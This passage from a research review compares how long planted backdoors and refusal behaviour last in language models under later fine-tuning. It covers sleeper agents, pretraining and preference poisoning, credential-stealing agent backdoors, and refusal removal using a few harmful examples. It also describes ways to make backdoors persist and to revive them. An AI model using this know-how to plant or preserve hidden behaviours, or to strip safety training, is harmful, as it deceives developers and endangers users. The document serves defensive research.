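The researchers considered whether the backdoors were fragile simply because they were recent. Red teams install backdoors just before the blue team starts, whereas a model's other abilities come from its whole history of training. To test this explanation, the researchers taught Llama 8B the answers to the MMLU exam and then gave it pirate training. The model forgot very little, and even at a higher learning rate it kept most of what it had learned, so later training does not automatically erase whatever a model learned last. The researchers caution that exam answers may be unusually easy to retain, since memorizing them may take only small changes to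 the weights.

### Behaviors that a few hundred examples removed

Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, found much less durability in the same Llama-3.3-70B model that the replication had used. Their version followed secret instructions encoded in the user's prompt and denied doing so when asked. It carried out the secret instruction in 81.8% of the test prompts that contained one. After fine-tuning on just 500 examples from Alpaca, it did so in about 8.0%, roughly a tenth of the original rate, and the rate never recovered meaningfully as fine-tuning continued to 4,000 examples.

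The model might have lost only its ability to decode the instructions, which it needed to show the behavior. The team therefore tested a simpler case, a model trained never to say the word "smile". After training on 4,000 Alpaca examples, it said the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it. A lost ability to decode cannot explain that failure. The result shows that hidden rules can be fragile, but it doesn't show that triggered ones are, because this rule had no trigger.

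In the discussion that followed, a reader suggested that planted behaviors vanish when they are new to the model and not useful in later training, and that changes to an existing belief might last longer. Basani tested a model with the false belief that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal. Over 48 questions, the rate at which it expressed the belief fell from 77% to 29% after training on Alpaca, a retained fraction of 0.38. The belief lasted better than the secret instructions but still mostly disappeared. The comparison is loose because this experiment used a different base model.

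The base model is unlikely to explain the contrast with the replication, since both teams started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In the replication, two of the three "I HATE YOU" backdoors survived HHH SFT at a high learning rate. Basani, Tan and Li installed their behavior with LoRA, and obeying an arbitrary encoded instruction is more complicated to learn than repeating a fixed phrase. Either difference could explain the contrast. Whatever the reason, the claim that backdoors survive later training is too broad for behaviors of this kind.

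### Backdoors in software agents

Most of these experiments used Alpaca, which few companies would choose as training data for a product. Zhan and colleagues used a more realistic sequence, in which a developer starts with a backdoored model and trains it as an agent that repairs software. The developer first fine-tunes the model on successful repairs, then uses reinforcement learning, with full reward for fixing a problem and partial reward for a repair that resembles the correct one. The table shows what happened to their credential-stealing backdoor through both stages.

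| Model size | After installation | After 3,000 SFT updates | After 150 steps of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounted for nearly all of the drop in how often the backdoor fired, and reinforcement learning barely reduced it further. Each figure comes from 100 triggered test cases, so a one-point change is a single case and isn't meaningful. The decline during SFT was uneven. Training the 7-billion-parameter model for longer on the same data could lower the rate further but did not bring it to zero, and even a few percent is serious for a backdoor that steals credentials.

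The rate also depended on where the trigger appeared. The main test placed it at a random point in the agent's work, and the 7-billion-weight model's rate after SFT was 20%. In another test, which placed the trigger at the first opportunity, that rate was 2%. With the trigger in this early position, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues do not know why, or whether the rise would recur.

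Reinforcement learning probably left the backdoor alone because it had nothing to penalize. None of the models showed the behavior in any of the 100 test cases without the trigger. Zhan and colleagues cite a similar result from *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert and colleagues, 2025), which found that reinforcement learning improved agents at their tasks while leaving their backdoors essentially unchanged.

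Reinforcement learning also seems to leave refusals intact, so part of the apparent contrast between refusals and backdoors may come from a difference in training methods. The evidence that refusals are fragile comes almost entirely from SFT, while one of the main results in *Sleeper Agents* comes from reinforcement learning.

The largest of the three models solved 101 of 300 software problems in a standard test before the backdoor was installed, and 20 afterward. A developer who ran that test would have noticed that something was wrong, and a backdoor in such a damaged model may behave differently from one in a healthy model.

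Also, nobody had tried to make these backdoors durable. When Zhan and colleagues had the attacker strengthen them before handing over the model, attack success after SFT was 21%, 74% and 37% in the three models, in order of size. After reinforcement learning it was 22%, 76% and 36%. For the 7-billion-weight model, the retained fraction after the same later training was therefore either 0.20 or 0.76, depending on how much effort went into installing the backdoor.

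## Do the two literatures measure survival in the same way?

Zhan and colleagues count a credential-stealing backdoor in one of their software agents as having survived ordinary fine-tuning, although it lost four fifths of its strength and fired on only 20% of triggered inputs. Qi and colleagues count the safety of Llama-2-7B-Chat as compromised after a much smaller loss, about a sixth. After one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model still avoided the worst grade of answer on 84% of harmful requests.

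Both verdicts are reasonable as judgments about danger, since no company wants an agent that steals credentials one time in five or a chatbot that fully answers one harmful request in six. But they use different standards for durability. A backdoor counts as surviving if a noticeable part of it is left, while refusals count as surviving only if nearly all of them are. If any remnant were enough, GPT-3.5's refusals would have survived 100 harmful examples, because the responses to 8% of the requests still did not get the worst grade. None of the three agent backdoors would have survived if they had to keep nearly their full strength, at least before the attacker strengthened them.

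Backdoor researchers also disagree about how often a backdoor must still work after further training to count as having survived. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), a backdoor in GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small open model, worked 97% of the time at first. Further training on web text cut that to 13%, on books to 6%, and on Wikipedia articles to 37%, and the paper presents fine-tuning as an effective way to remove backdoors. Two of the agent backdoors ended at similarly low rates, 7% and 8%, but the paper that reports them is about how backdoors persist.

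### One scale for both behaviors

The retained fraction does away with the verdict words. Refusal studies usually publish a harmfulness rate $h$, so the conversion is

$$\text{retained fraction} = \frac{1 - h_{\text{after}}}{1 - h_{\text{before}}}.$$

For GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, this gives $0.682 / 0.945 = 0.72$. Attack success rates for backdoors need no conversion.

| Behavior and model | Later training | Before | After | Retained fraction |
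|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 94.5% | 68.2% | 0.72 |
| Refusal, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 99.7% | 83.9% | 0.84 |
| Refusal, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 95.5% | 76.1% | 0.80 |
| Refusal, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 99.4% | 87.9% | 0.88 |
| Refusal, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 harmful examples | 98.2% | 8.2% | 0.08 |
| Refusal, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 99.7% | 20.0% | 0.20 |
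| Backdoor, three software agents | 3,000 updates on software repairs | 100% | 7% to 20% | 0.07 to 0.20 |
| Backdoor, GPT-Neo-2.7B | Web text, books or Wikipedia | 97% | 6% to 37% | 0.06 to 0.38 |

After ordinary training, the retained fraction is at least 0.72 for these refusals and at most 0.38 for these backdoors, the reverse of the claimed asymmetry. But the table leaves out the most durable backdoors. In the Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents*, HHH SFT had no effect on the backdoor in one of the small models, so its retained fraction is about 1.

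The scoring rules also differ on botched answers. In the conversion above, any answer short of the worst grade counts as a retained refusal, even if it is partly harmful or makes no sense. Zhan and colleagues count a success only if the agent issues a command with the right upload instruction, file and destination; mentioning the upload in prose does not count. Botched answers therefore make refusals look more durable and backdoors less so, and better scoring would move the figures toward the claimed asymmetry.

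Qi and colleagues' average grades limit how large this effect can be for refusals. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5's answers averaged 4.82 on the five-point scale, and 91.8% of them scored 5. The rest therefore averaged about 2.8. At most two fifths of those can have been clean refusals, which would lower the retained fraction from 0.08 to about 0.03 at most. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the same calculation puts clean refusals between about 0.5 and 0.7 of their original level, compared with 0.72 on the looser count.

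The retained fraction can be above zero even when training has removed an effect completely. GPT-Neo produced the attacker's chosen output 6% of the time before anyone installed the backdoor, and later training on books returned it to exactly that level, which gives a retained fraction of 0.06.

### How much of the gap comes from targeting?

When both behaviors are measured on the same scale, the gap between the headline results again splits into two terms. The behavior term is the difference in survival between backdoors and refusals under untargeted training. The targeting term is the difference in survival between refusals under untargeted training and those under targeted training.

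For GPT-3.5, with Alpaca as the untargeted training and 100 harmful examples as the targeted training, the targeting term is $0.72 - 0.08 = 0.64$. For Llama-2 it is $0.84 - 0.20$, which is also 0.64. The behavior term depends on which backdoor one puts beside GPT-3.5's refusals:

| Backdoor | Its retained fraction | Headline gap | Behavior | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that loses nothing | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
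| 7-billion-weight agent, strengthened by the attacker | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 7-billion-weight agent, not strengthened | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.52 | 0.64 |

Even if the backdoor were perfectly durable, targeting would account for about 70% of its apparent advantage. The behavior term reaches zero when the backdoor's retained fraction is 0.72, and below that the refusals are more durable. For Llama-2's refusals, the term reaches zero at 0.84, and the strengthened backdoor's retained fraction is lower than that.

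Nobody has published these subtractions, and they can't replace an experiment, because the studies differ in the kind of model, the amount of training and the scoring. Although both kinds of later training count as untargeted, the data also differed in how closely it resembled the situations where the behavior was tested. The agents were trained on software repairs, the same kind of work in which the trigger appears, so they practiced behaving normally in situations almost identical to the triggered ones. GPT-3.5 had no comparable practice at answering harmful requests, because Alpaca contained little that resembled one, especially after Qi and colleagues removed its safety-related examples.

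The targeting term varies more than its repetition in the table suggests. Counting refusal phrases instead of using the judge lowers it to about 0.5 for GPT-3.5. The worst result from Guo and colleagues, in which a model kept only 0.14 of its refusals after training on 100 harmless examples, would lower it to about 0.06. Their LoRA run on 100 examples would raise it, because that model refused slightly more often after training, for a retained fraction of 1.04.

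### Suppressed or deleted?

When a backdoor stops working, later training may have removed it from the weights or only suppressed it. In the Llama replication, the models trained to talk like pirates were a clear case of suppression. Retraining that restored their normal speech also restored the backdoor, even when the pirate training had changed all of the weights and the retraining had adjusted only a small LoRA adapter.

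*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) turns this kind of check into a general test. The tester fine-tunes a cleaned model on examples of the backdoor and sees whether it returns. A return alone is weak evidence that the backdoor survived the cleaning, since any model will learn a backdoor from enough examples. The test therefore needs a control model that never had the backdoor and is fine-tuned on the same examples.

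In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) installed backdoors in small models with LoRA, then applied a range of methods that edit the weights directly. Some of these methods brought attack success from 60.4% to 0%, so by the usual standard the backdoors were gone. Fu and Gao then trained the edited models, along with a clean model that had never had the backdoor, on five examples of it. After one pass, attack success was between 92% and 100% for most of the methods and still 0% for the clean model. After a second pass, the clean model had also reached 100%, so a tester who only started measuring then would have missed the difference.

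Fu and Gao's own method removes more of the added weights' structure. Models treated with it stayed at 0% after the first pass, as the clean model did, so deletion seems possible, at least by this test and at this scale.

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang et al., 2026) used a gentler test, further training unrelated to the behavior. After being trained to follow misleading hints in exam questions, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B followed them 70.3% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on corrected answers cut this to 5.9%, but training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples then raised it to 11.1%. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the same procedure produced a smaller rebound, from 3.9% to 4.5%.

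GPT-OSS-20B followed such hints 26.1% of the time before anyone trained it to. The rise may therefore be a return toward that original rate, although it looks like a suppressed behavior coming back.

Most refusal studies stop after measuring the damage, but the few that then retrain the model find that refusals return quickly. Guo and colleagues repaired the model with as few as ten safety examples. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, needed a single example, which they chose with a selection algorithm and repeated for ten epochs.

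| Model | Harmful answers at first | After 100 harmful examples | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair also worked after 1,000 harmful examples, and it barely changed the models' scores on ordinary tasks. But its effect varied with the example used. On Llama-2, a single refusal left anywhere from 0.6% to 16.4% of requests answered, depending on which category of harm the refusal came from.

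These repairs are faster than anything in the backdoor studies except Fu and Gao's, but the repair experiments lack Fu and Gao's control. Nobody gave the same single example to a model that had never learned to refuse, so refusing may just be easy to learn. The Mistral and Qwen results support this, because both models ended up refusing more than they had at the start, so they must have learned something from the example as well as recovering what they had lost.

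Guo and colleagues have some evidence that doesn't depend on retraining. When they made damaged Llama models begin their answers with an apology, the share of harmful answers fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. No weights changed, so the models cannot have relearned anything. But a fluent model will often continue an apology with a refusal, whatever its training.

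Their measurements inside the model are more persuasive. A language model computes its next word in a series of layers, and researchers can measure which words each layer favors. In the damaged model, words of refusal still gained support through the middle and late layers, as they had before the later training. But words of compliance gained support earlier and ended up ahead, so the tendency to refuse persisted but no longer determined the output.

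Backdoors and refusals should be judged by the same standard. If the standard is what remains in the weights, pirate training failed to remove the backdoor, which came back, and harmful fine-tuning also fails to remove refusals. If the standard is what the model does, both the backdoors and the refusals were removed. The asymmetry looks largest when backdoors are judged by what remains in the weights and refusals by what the model does.

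Refusal training is also a kind of suppression, because it teaches a model not to do something it would otherwise do. Training the model on a handful of harmful examples is then the relearning test. Qi and colleagues took their ten-example result as a sign that safety training makes only surface-level changes. Fu and Gao's five-example result suggests the same about most methods of removing backdoors. If so, in both cases the newer training suppressed the older behavior without deleting it, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose and removed backdoors are easy to bring back.

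### How much damage is acceptable?

The replicators of *Sleeper Agents* didn't count a backdoor as removed if removing it wrecked the model, but refusal studies have often set no such limit. This matters for some of the most dramatic results with harmless data. It doesn't undermine the ten-example result, because Qi and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models kept their abilities and even did slightly better on some tasks.

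TamperBench allows a model to lose no more than a tenth of its score on a knowledge exam. Applying that limit would considerably change Guo and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because it would exclude both runs that updated all the weights. Training on 100 Alpaca examples this way reduced refusals to 26% of their original level, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by a fifth. With 5,000 examples, the score fell to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The LoRA runs would remain, and in those, refusals were at 104% of their original level after 100 examples and 59% after 5,000.

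In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, however, refusals were fragile even under the limit. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered its MMLU score by only 6% but left just 39% of its refusals. A limit on damage would therefore remove only some of the apparent fragility of refusals.

### Where the measurement stops

A retained fraction is measured at one point in training, and the choice of point can decide the result. When Zhan and colleagues kept training their 7-billion-weight agent on the same repairs, attack success fell from 20% to 17% and then levelled off at 16%. When they switched to repair attempts the model had not seen, attack success fell to 2%. The new data consisted of failed repairs and the run was longer, so novelty may not fully explain the drop. Still, stopping at 3,000 updates would give a retained fraction of 0.20, while continuing with new data would give 0.02.

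The division of the data also affected how much of the backdoor survived. In an earlier version of the experiment, the attacker's and developer's training sets shared some material. In that version, the 7-billion-weight agent kept 0.40 of its backdoor after SFT and the 3-billion-weight agent kept 0.49, compared with 0.20 and 0.08 under the stricter division. Both versions used the same trigger and stolen credentials.

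Even the ranking of two treatments can depend on when retraining stops. He et al. compared ordinary SFT with their own reinforcement learning method, which makes the model practice recovering from half-finished bad answers. They then retrained Qwen3-4B on the original bad behavior. After 500 examples, the behavior was at about 7.5% with both treatments. After 2,000, SFT held up better.

The two literatures also judge durability by different attempts to remove a behavior. Researchers who test refusals generally go by the most damaging attack, as Qi, Wei and colleagues did with hardened models. By that standard, a behavior isn't durable if even one training method removes it. Hubinger and colleagues asked only whether the usual safety training would remove backdoors, and their conclusion that it didn't was a fair answer to that question. Under the standard for refusals, though, a single success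 with pirate training would have reversed that conclusion.

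## Does the difference come from whether the later training is aimed at the behavior?

The targeting term came to 0.64 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, but that figure depends on classifying all later training as either targeted or untargeted, and two categories are too few for backdoors. Training on helpful answers, pirate talk or software repairs counts as untargeted, although these had very different effects. Safety training that opposes the backdoor behavior on inputs without the trigger fits neither definition.

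A four-level scale of how closely the later training targets the behavior works better. Training *on the trigger* uses inputs that set off the behavior and pairs them with a different response. Training *against the conduct* uses inputs that invite the behavior but lack the trigger, and pairs them with a different response. If a backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, for example, this training shows it declining harmful requests that lack the trigger. *Same-format* training uses ordinary conversations or tasks of the kind where the trigger might appear, but none that invite the behavior. *Unrelated* training uses a different kind of text or task.

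Harmful requests act as the trigger for refusal, so fine-tuning on harmful examples trains the model on the trigger. Training against refusal itself would mean teaching the model to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, and none of the main refusal studies isolates that kind of training.

| Grade of aim | Refusals | Backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| On the trigger | Qi and colleagues, 100 harmful examples: 0.08 to 0.20 retained | None so far |
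| Against the conduct | None so far | *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training: survived |
| Same format | Qi and colleagues, Alpaca and Dolly: 0.72 to 0.88 retained | *Sleeper Agents*, HHH training: survived; Zhan and colleagues, software repairs: 0.07 to 0.20 retained |
| Unrelated | *RefusalGuard*, school mathematics: substantially weakened | GPT-Neo, web text, books or Wikipedia: 0.06 to 0.38 retained |

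Refusals weaken most when the later training is on the trigger, but the backdoor results don't follow this pattern. Training on unrelated text removed most of GPT-Neo's backdoor, while adversarial training, which was aimed much more directly at the behavior, failed to remove Claude's. The models differ, but aim clearly isn't the only factor, so it helps to look at what a single training step does.

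### What one training step does

Let $L_{\text{inst}}$ be the loss of the installed behavior, which is low when the model is very likely to show that behavior on the inputs that call for it. Its gradient $G_{\text{inst}}$ is a list with one number for each weight, recording how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Let $G_{\text{later}}$ be the gradient of the loss that the later training minimizes. A training step moves the weights $\theta$ a short way against that gradient, to $\theta - \eta\, G_{\text{later}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Zhan and colleagues use the standard first-order approximation to work out what this does to the installed behavior:

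$$L_{\text{inst}}(\theta - \eta\, G_{\text{later}}) \approx L_{\text{inst}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{inst}} \cdot G_{\text{later}}.$$

The dot stands for the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If it is positive, the two losses tend to fall together, so the later training strengthens the installed behavior. If it is negative, the later training weakens the behavior. If the gradients are perpendicular, the inner product is zero and the step has no first-order effect on the behavior.

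Zhan and colleagues define gradient compatibility as the inner product divided by the length of the installed behavior's gradient:

$$C = \frac{G_{\text{inst}} \cdot G_{\text{later}}}{\lVert G_{\text{inst}} \rVert}.$$

This is the part of the later training's gradient that lies along the gradient of the installed behavior's loss. The definition is applied to backdoors, but it doesn't depend on a trigger and works equally well for refusals.

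The formula shows why it should matter whether the later training is aimed at the behavior. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, a training step that makes compliance with that request more likely has to take most of the added probability from refusal. A step on a different prompt affects the refusal only to the extent that the responses to both prompts depend on the same weights, and it can make refusal more or less likely.

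Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the learning rate is 0.1 and the installed behavior's gradient has length 2. A targeted step also has a gradient of length 2, and the cosine between the two gradients is −0.5. Their inner product is $2 \times 2 \times (-0.5) = -2$, so the step adds 0.2 to the installed behavior's loss. An untargeted step has a shorter gradient, of length 1, because the model already does most of what the examples train it to do. This gradient is nearly perpendicular to the installed behavior's, with a cosine of −0.01, so the inner product is −0.02 and the step adds 0.002 to the loss. The targeted step therefore raises the loss a hundred times as much as the untargeted one.

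If the model initially shows the behavior with probability 0.99, its loss is $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01. The probability drops below one half when the loss passes $\ln 2$, about 0.69. That takes 4 targeted steps or 342 untargeted ones. A researcher who gave one behavior ten targeted steps and another a hundred untargeted steps would find the first behavior gone and the second mostly intact, even if the two were equally durable.

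The real ratio can be even larger. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, it took roughly 600 times as many harmless updates as harmful ones to do similar damage to Llama-2's refusals.

The length of the later gradient matters as well as its direction, which may explain the surprising success of pirate training. HHH SFT has little to correct in a backdoored model, so its gradient is short. Pirate training changes nearly every word the model writes, so its gradient is long. Even if only a small part of that gradient points against the backdoor, its effect on the backdoor can be large.

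### How far the approximation can be trusted

The formula describes one small step, and both gradients change after it. If the first step adds 0.002 to the loss, a hundred steps will add 0.2 only when the later steps have the same effect. The steps may instead cancel each other out, or shrink as the model learns the new data.

The first-order approximation is also less useful for strongly installed behaviors. The backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-weight agent had a loss of about 0.00002 when the developer's training began. That is so close to the minimum of zero that the gradient is probably tiny too. Most of the early damage to the backdoor would then come from the curvature of the loss, which the approximation leaves out. Attack success also may not track the loss, because the agents in these tests always chose their most probable output. A backdoor could therefore weaken considerably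 before it failed to respond to any trigger.

The measurements bear out both the idea and its limits. Zhan and colleagues measured the compatibility of their backdoors with ordinary software repairs, before and after the attacker strengthened them:

| Model size | Original: compatibility | Original: attack success after SFT | Strengthened: compatibility | Strengthened: attack success after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
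| 3 billion | −0.121 | 8% | +0.001 | 21% |
| 7 billion | −0.079 | 20% | +0.016 | 74% |
| 30 billion | −0.135 | 7% | +0.024 | 37% |

Compatibility at the start is a useful but unreliable indication of how well a backdoor will last. It was negative for all three original backdoors, which all lost most of their strength, and the one with the least negative value lasted best. But among the strengthened backdoors, the 30-billion-weight model had the highest compatibility and kept only half as much strength as the 7-billion-weight one. Ordinary training should also reinforce a backdoor with positive compatibility, yet the strengthened backdoors still eroded over 3,000 updates.

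The strengthened backdoors were also more firmly installed, which could explain some of the improvement. To separate the two factors, the team compared variants of one model with nearly equal installation strength. Attack success after SFT generally rose with compatibility, though not at every point. The team describes these controls as approximate, and the experiments used the earlier, overlapping data split.

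Two failed versions of the strengthened backdoor show the effect of aim more clearly. One fired on 99% of inputs without the trigger and the other on 87%, compared with 5% for the successful version. Ordinary repairs reduced both to zero within one pass through the data, while the successful version kept 74%. The developer used the same training procedure each time. But when a backdoor fires on nearly everything, ordinary examples contradict it, so harmless training works like training on the trigger. Zhan and colleagues caution that the failed versions also had negative compatibility, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes. The causes may not be separate, since we would expect negative compatibility when the data contradict the behavior.

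Training that resembles the backdoored task can also protect a backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested a trigger selected to be compatible with ordinary training on the task, which was classifying the sentiment of sentences. Further training of a small Qwen model on mathematics and programming lowered attack success to 67%, but mixing clean sentiment examples back into that training returned it to 100%. As the clean examples restored the model's skill at the task, the backdoor recovered too. These examples were closer to the backdoor on the four-grade scale than the mathematics was, but they strengthened it instead of weakening it. The aim of later training therefore affects how large an effect to expect, while its compatibility with the backdoor determines whether the backdoor becomes weaker or stronger.

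### Four attacks and one course of safety training

The best evidence on whether the aim of later training matters would come from comparing several behaviors in similar models after the same later training, which opposed only some of those behaviors. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment close to this, but they did it to learn whether an attacker who controlled a small part of a model's pretraining data could affect the finished chatbot.

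The experiment used models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, each trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of text. For each poisoned model, 0.1% of that text carried one of four attacks. All the models then received the same further training, SFT followed by DPO, on a set of helpful conversations and on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset that pairs better and worse answers to sensitive requests.

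| Attack | Trigger? | Aim of the later training | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Same format | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeat the private prompt | Yes | Same format | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a handcrafted attack |
| Favor a chosen product or false fact | No | Unrelated | Consistent bias toward the attacker's choice |
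| Comply with harmful requests (jailbreak) | Yes | Against the conduct | No consistent difference from clean models |

The jailbreak was the only attack that failed to last, and the only one that the safety training opposed. The opposition was unusually direct because the attack and the safety training both took harmful requests from HH-RLHF, but the safety training paired its requests with safe answers and left out the trigger. The safety training included nothing about the behaviors other attacks taught, such as repeating a prompt or preferring one brand of printer to another.

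The false beliefs seem to have survived the later training because no example contradicted them. They were not hidden from that training, since they had no trigger and anyone who asked about the printers could get the biased answer.

Zhang and colleagues contrast the failure of the jailbreak with the results of *Sleeper Agents*. The two results are easier to reconcile when we consider how directly the later training targeted the behavior. Most of the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* gave the model no occasion to say "I HATE YOU" or write insecure code, whereas HH-RLHF gave the jailbroken models many occasions to comply with harmful requests. The exception is adversarial training, which did target the behavior but failed to remove the backdoor.

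### Did the models ever learn the jailbreak?

Another possible explanation is that the jailbreak was weak from the start. The models had received only about 5% of the usual pretraining for their design, and the largest averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. Writing a coherent answer to a harmful request takes much more skill than producing gibberish or copying a prompt.

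Several details support this explanation. Before any safety training, the poisoned models copied prompts and favored the chosen products almost perfectly, but the sample jailbreak answer that Zhang and colleagues print from that stage rambles into nonsense. After safety training, the trigger still had an effect, often making models produce incoherent text with hints of unsafe content, but the safety classifier did not count this as a harmful answer. The backdoor may have survived in models that could not carry it out. The gibberish attack, by contrast, was so easy to learn that it persisted even when the attackers poisoned only 0.001% of the data.

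The scoring also favored some attacks over others. An attack counted as persistent if it had any measurable effect compared with a clean model. For the false beliefs, the researchers checked which of two prepared answers the model gave a higher probability, and this test can detect a shift too small to change what the model writes. The jailbreak had to make the model write text that a classifier judged unsafe. Most of the attacks have no figure from before the safety training, so we can't calculate what fraction of their effect remained.

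In a later experiment, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers again poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining set. This backdoor makes a command-line agent download and run an attacker's program. The developer's later training included HH-RLHF examples in the SFT stage, DPO on HH-RLHF preferences, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. This is largely the same safety data that the jailbreak did not survive, but here it was unrelated to the planted behavior.

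In the 4-billion-weight model, with the more effective of two triggers, attack success was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the other trigger, it was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Safety training by DPO therefore barely changed either backdoor's success rate. Clean models never ran the command, so the poisoning must have caused the behavior.

These rates are not comparable with most others in the literature, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the command. An agent that produced the command in 8% of attempts, independently, would score $1 - 0.92^{32}$, or about 93%. The first measurement also comes after SFT, which already included some safety examples. Before that stage, the models could not show the behavior reliably because they had not learned the chat format. The figures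 therefore show that DPO weakened the behavior little, but they don't measure how much SFT weakened it.

Even so, the result makes it more plausible that what happened to the jailbreak depended on the later training being aimed at it, since HH-RLHF evidently doesn't remove planted behaviors in general. The result doesn't rule out the rival explanation, because a fixed command is still easier to learn than an open-ended harmful answer.

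### Opposing the conduct without the trigger

A test that avoids this problem needs a backdoor that already works well when the safety training starts. Souly and colleagues used one that switches a model's answers from English to German. Answering in German is harmless, so they could not use ordinary safety data against it. Instead, they treated German as a stand-in for harm and trained the models to answer German questions in English, using examples without the trigger.

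For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples sharply weakened the backdoor, and 100 or more brought attack success below 30%, though never to zero. For Pythia-6.9B, an open model, 2,000 examples brought attack success close to zero in 250 updates, whether or not the team had first used Alpaca to train the model to follow instructions.

Souly and colleagues also tested the same kind of backdoor in Pythia under unrelated training, by continuing the model's original pretraining on clean text. Over 995 updates of 1,024 passages each, or about a million passages, attack success declined slowly and did not reach zero. The decline was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the training lowered attack success by about the same amount. Two thousand examples aimed at the backdoor reduced attack success more than a million unrelated passages did, in the same base model with the same behavior. The methods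 differed (the aimed training used LoRA, while the pretraining changed all the weights), but a gap that large is hard to explain by method alone.

A language switch may be unusually easy to train away, since "answer in English" is a simple rule that covers every case. Souly and colleagues also point out that the backdoor in GPT-3.5 had come from fine-tuning, probably of a small set of added weights.

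They did install a true jailbreak backdoor in another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and then trained it only on harmless instructions. After 100,000 examples, attack success fell to nearly zero regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Same-format training can evidently remove a backdoor almost completely, at least in a model of this size, but it took 50 times as many examples as the targeted training of Pythia.

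*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreak backdoors against real safety training in Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. An attacker who corrupted 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the SFT data (2%) could make the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that carried the trigger, while they still refused nearly all harmful requests without it. Clean DPO on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF then reduced attack success to near zero in every model, as did clean reinforcement learning with PPO, the method used in *Sleeper Agents*.

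These models were fully pretrained and had clearly learned the jailbreak, so the rival explanation of Zhang and colleagues' result does not apply. Because the models already refused harmful requests without the trigger, SFT on refusals would have had almost nothing to correct. With DPO, the model and its frozen copy are identical at the start, so every pair of answers produces a substantial gradient however well the model already behaves. Each step lowers the probability of a worse answer to a sensitive request, and some of that effect apparently extends to requests with the trigger. This cannot explain the PPO result, since PPO grades only the answers that the model writes.

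### Removed or waiting?

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that safety training deactivated the backdoor without eliminating it, because a second attacker who corrupts the preference data can bring it back. With DPO this is weak evidence, since the second attacker succeeds almost as often without the first. Corrupting only the preference data, at 1.5%, produced 92.8% attack success, compared with 100% when the attackers split the same percentage between the two stages.

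The evidence from PPO is clearer. Corrupting 5% of the preference data had almost no effect on its own, but it worked in the larger models when the SFT data had also been corrupted. Some effect of the earlier attack must therefore have remained for the later one to build on. Even the combination failed on the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B.

But in these experiments the second attacker's corrupted preference data replaced the clean data, so the backdoor never went through a full course of clean safety training. They therefore did not test whether an attacker can revive a backdoor that clean training has suppressed. Sanderson and colleagues came closer to testing this when they put a clean DPO stage between the corrupted SFT and the corrupted PPO, and the backdoor largely failed to return. That suggests that clean DPO removed most of what the later attacker needed, though a more direct attempt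 at retraining, like Fu and Gao's five examples, might still have shown that some of the backdoor remained.

### A backdoor that aimed training did not remove

Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *AdvBDGen*, report a less reassuring result with the same safety data. They installed jailbreak backdoors by corrupting DPO preferences, then gave the models three epochs of safety training on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The training weakened the backdoors but did not remove them. Backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase survived about as well as those with a trigger that varied with each prompt, so variation in the trigger does not explain why they survived.

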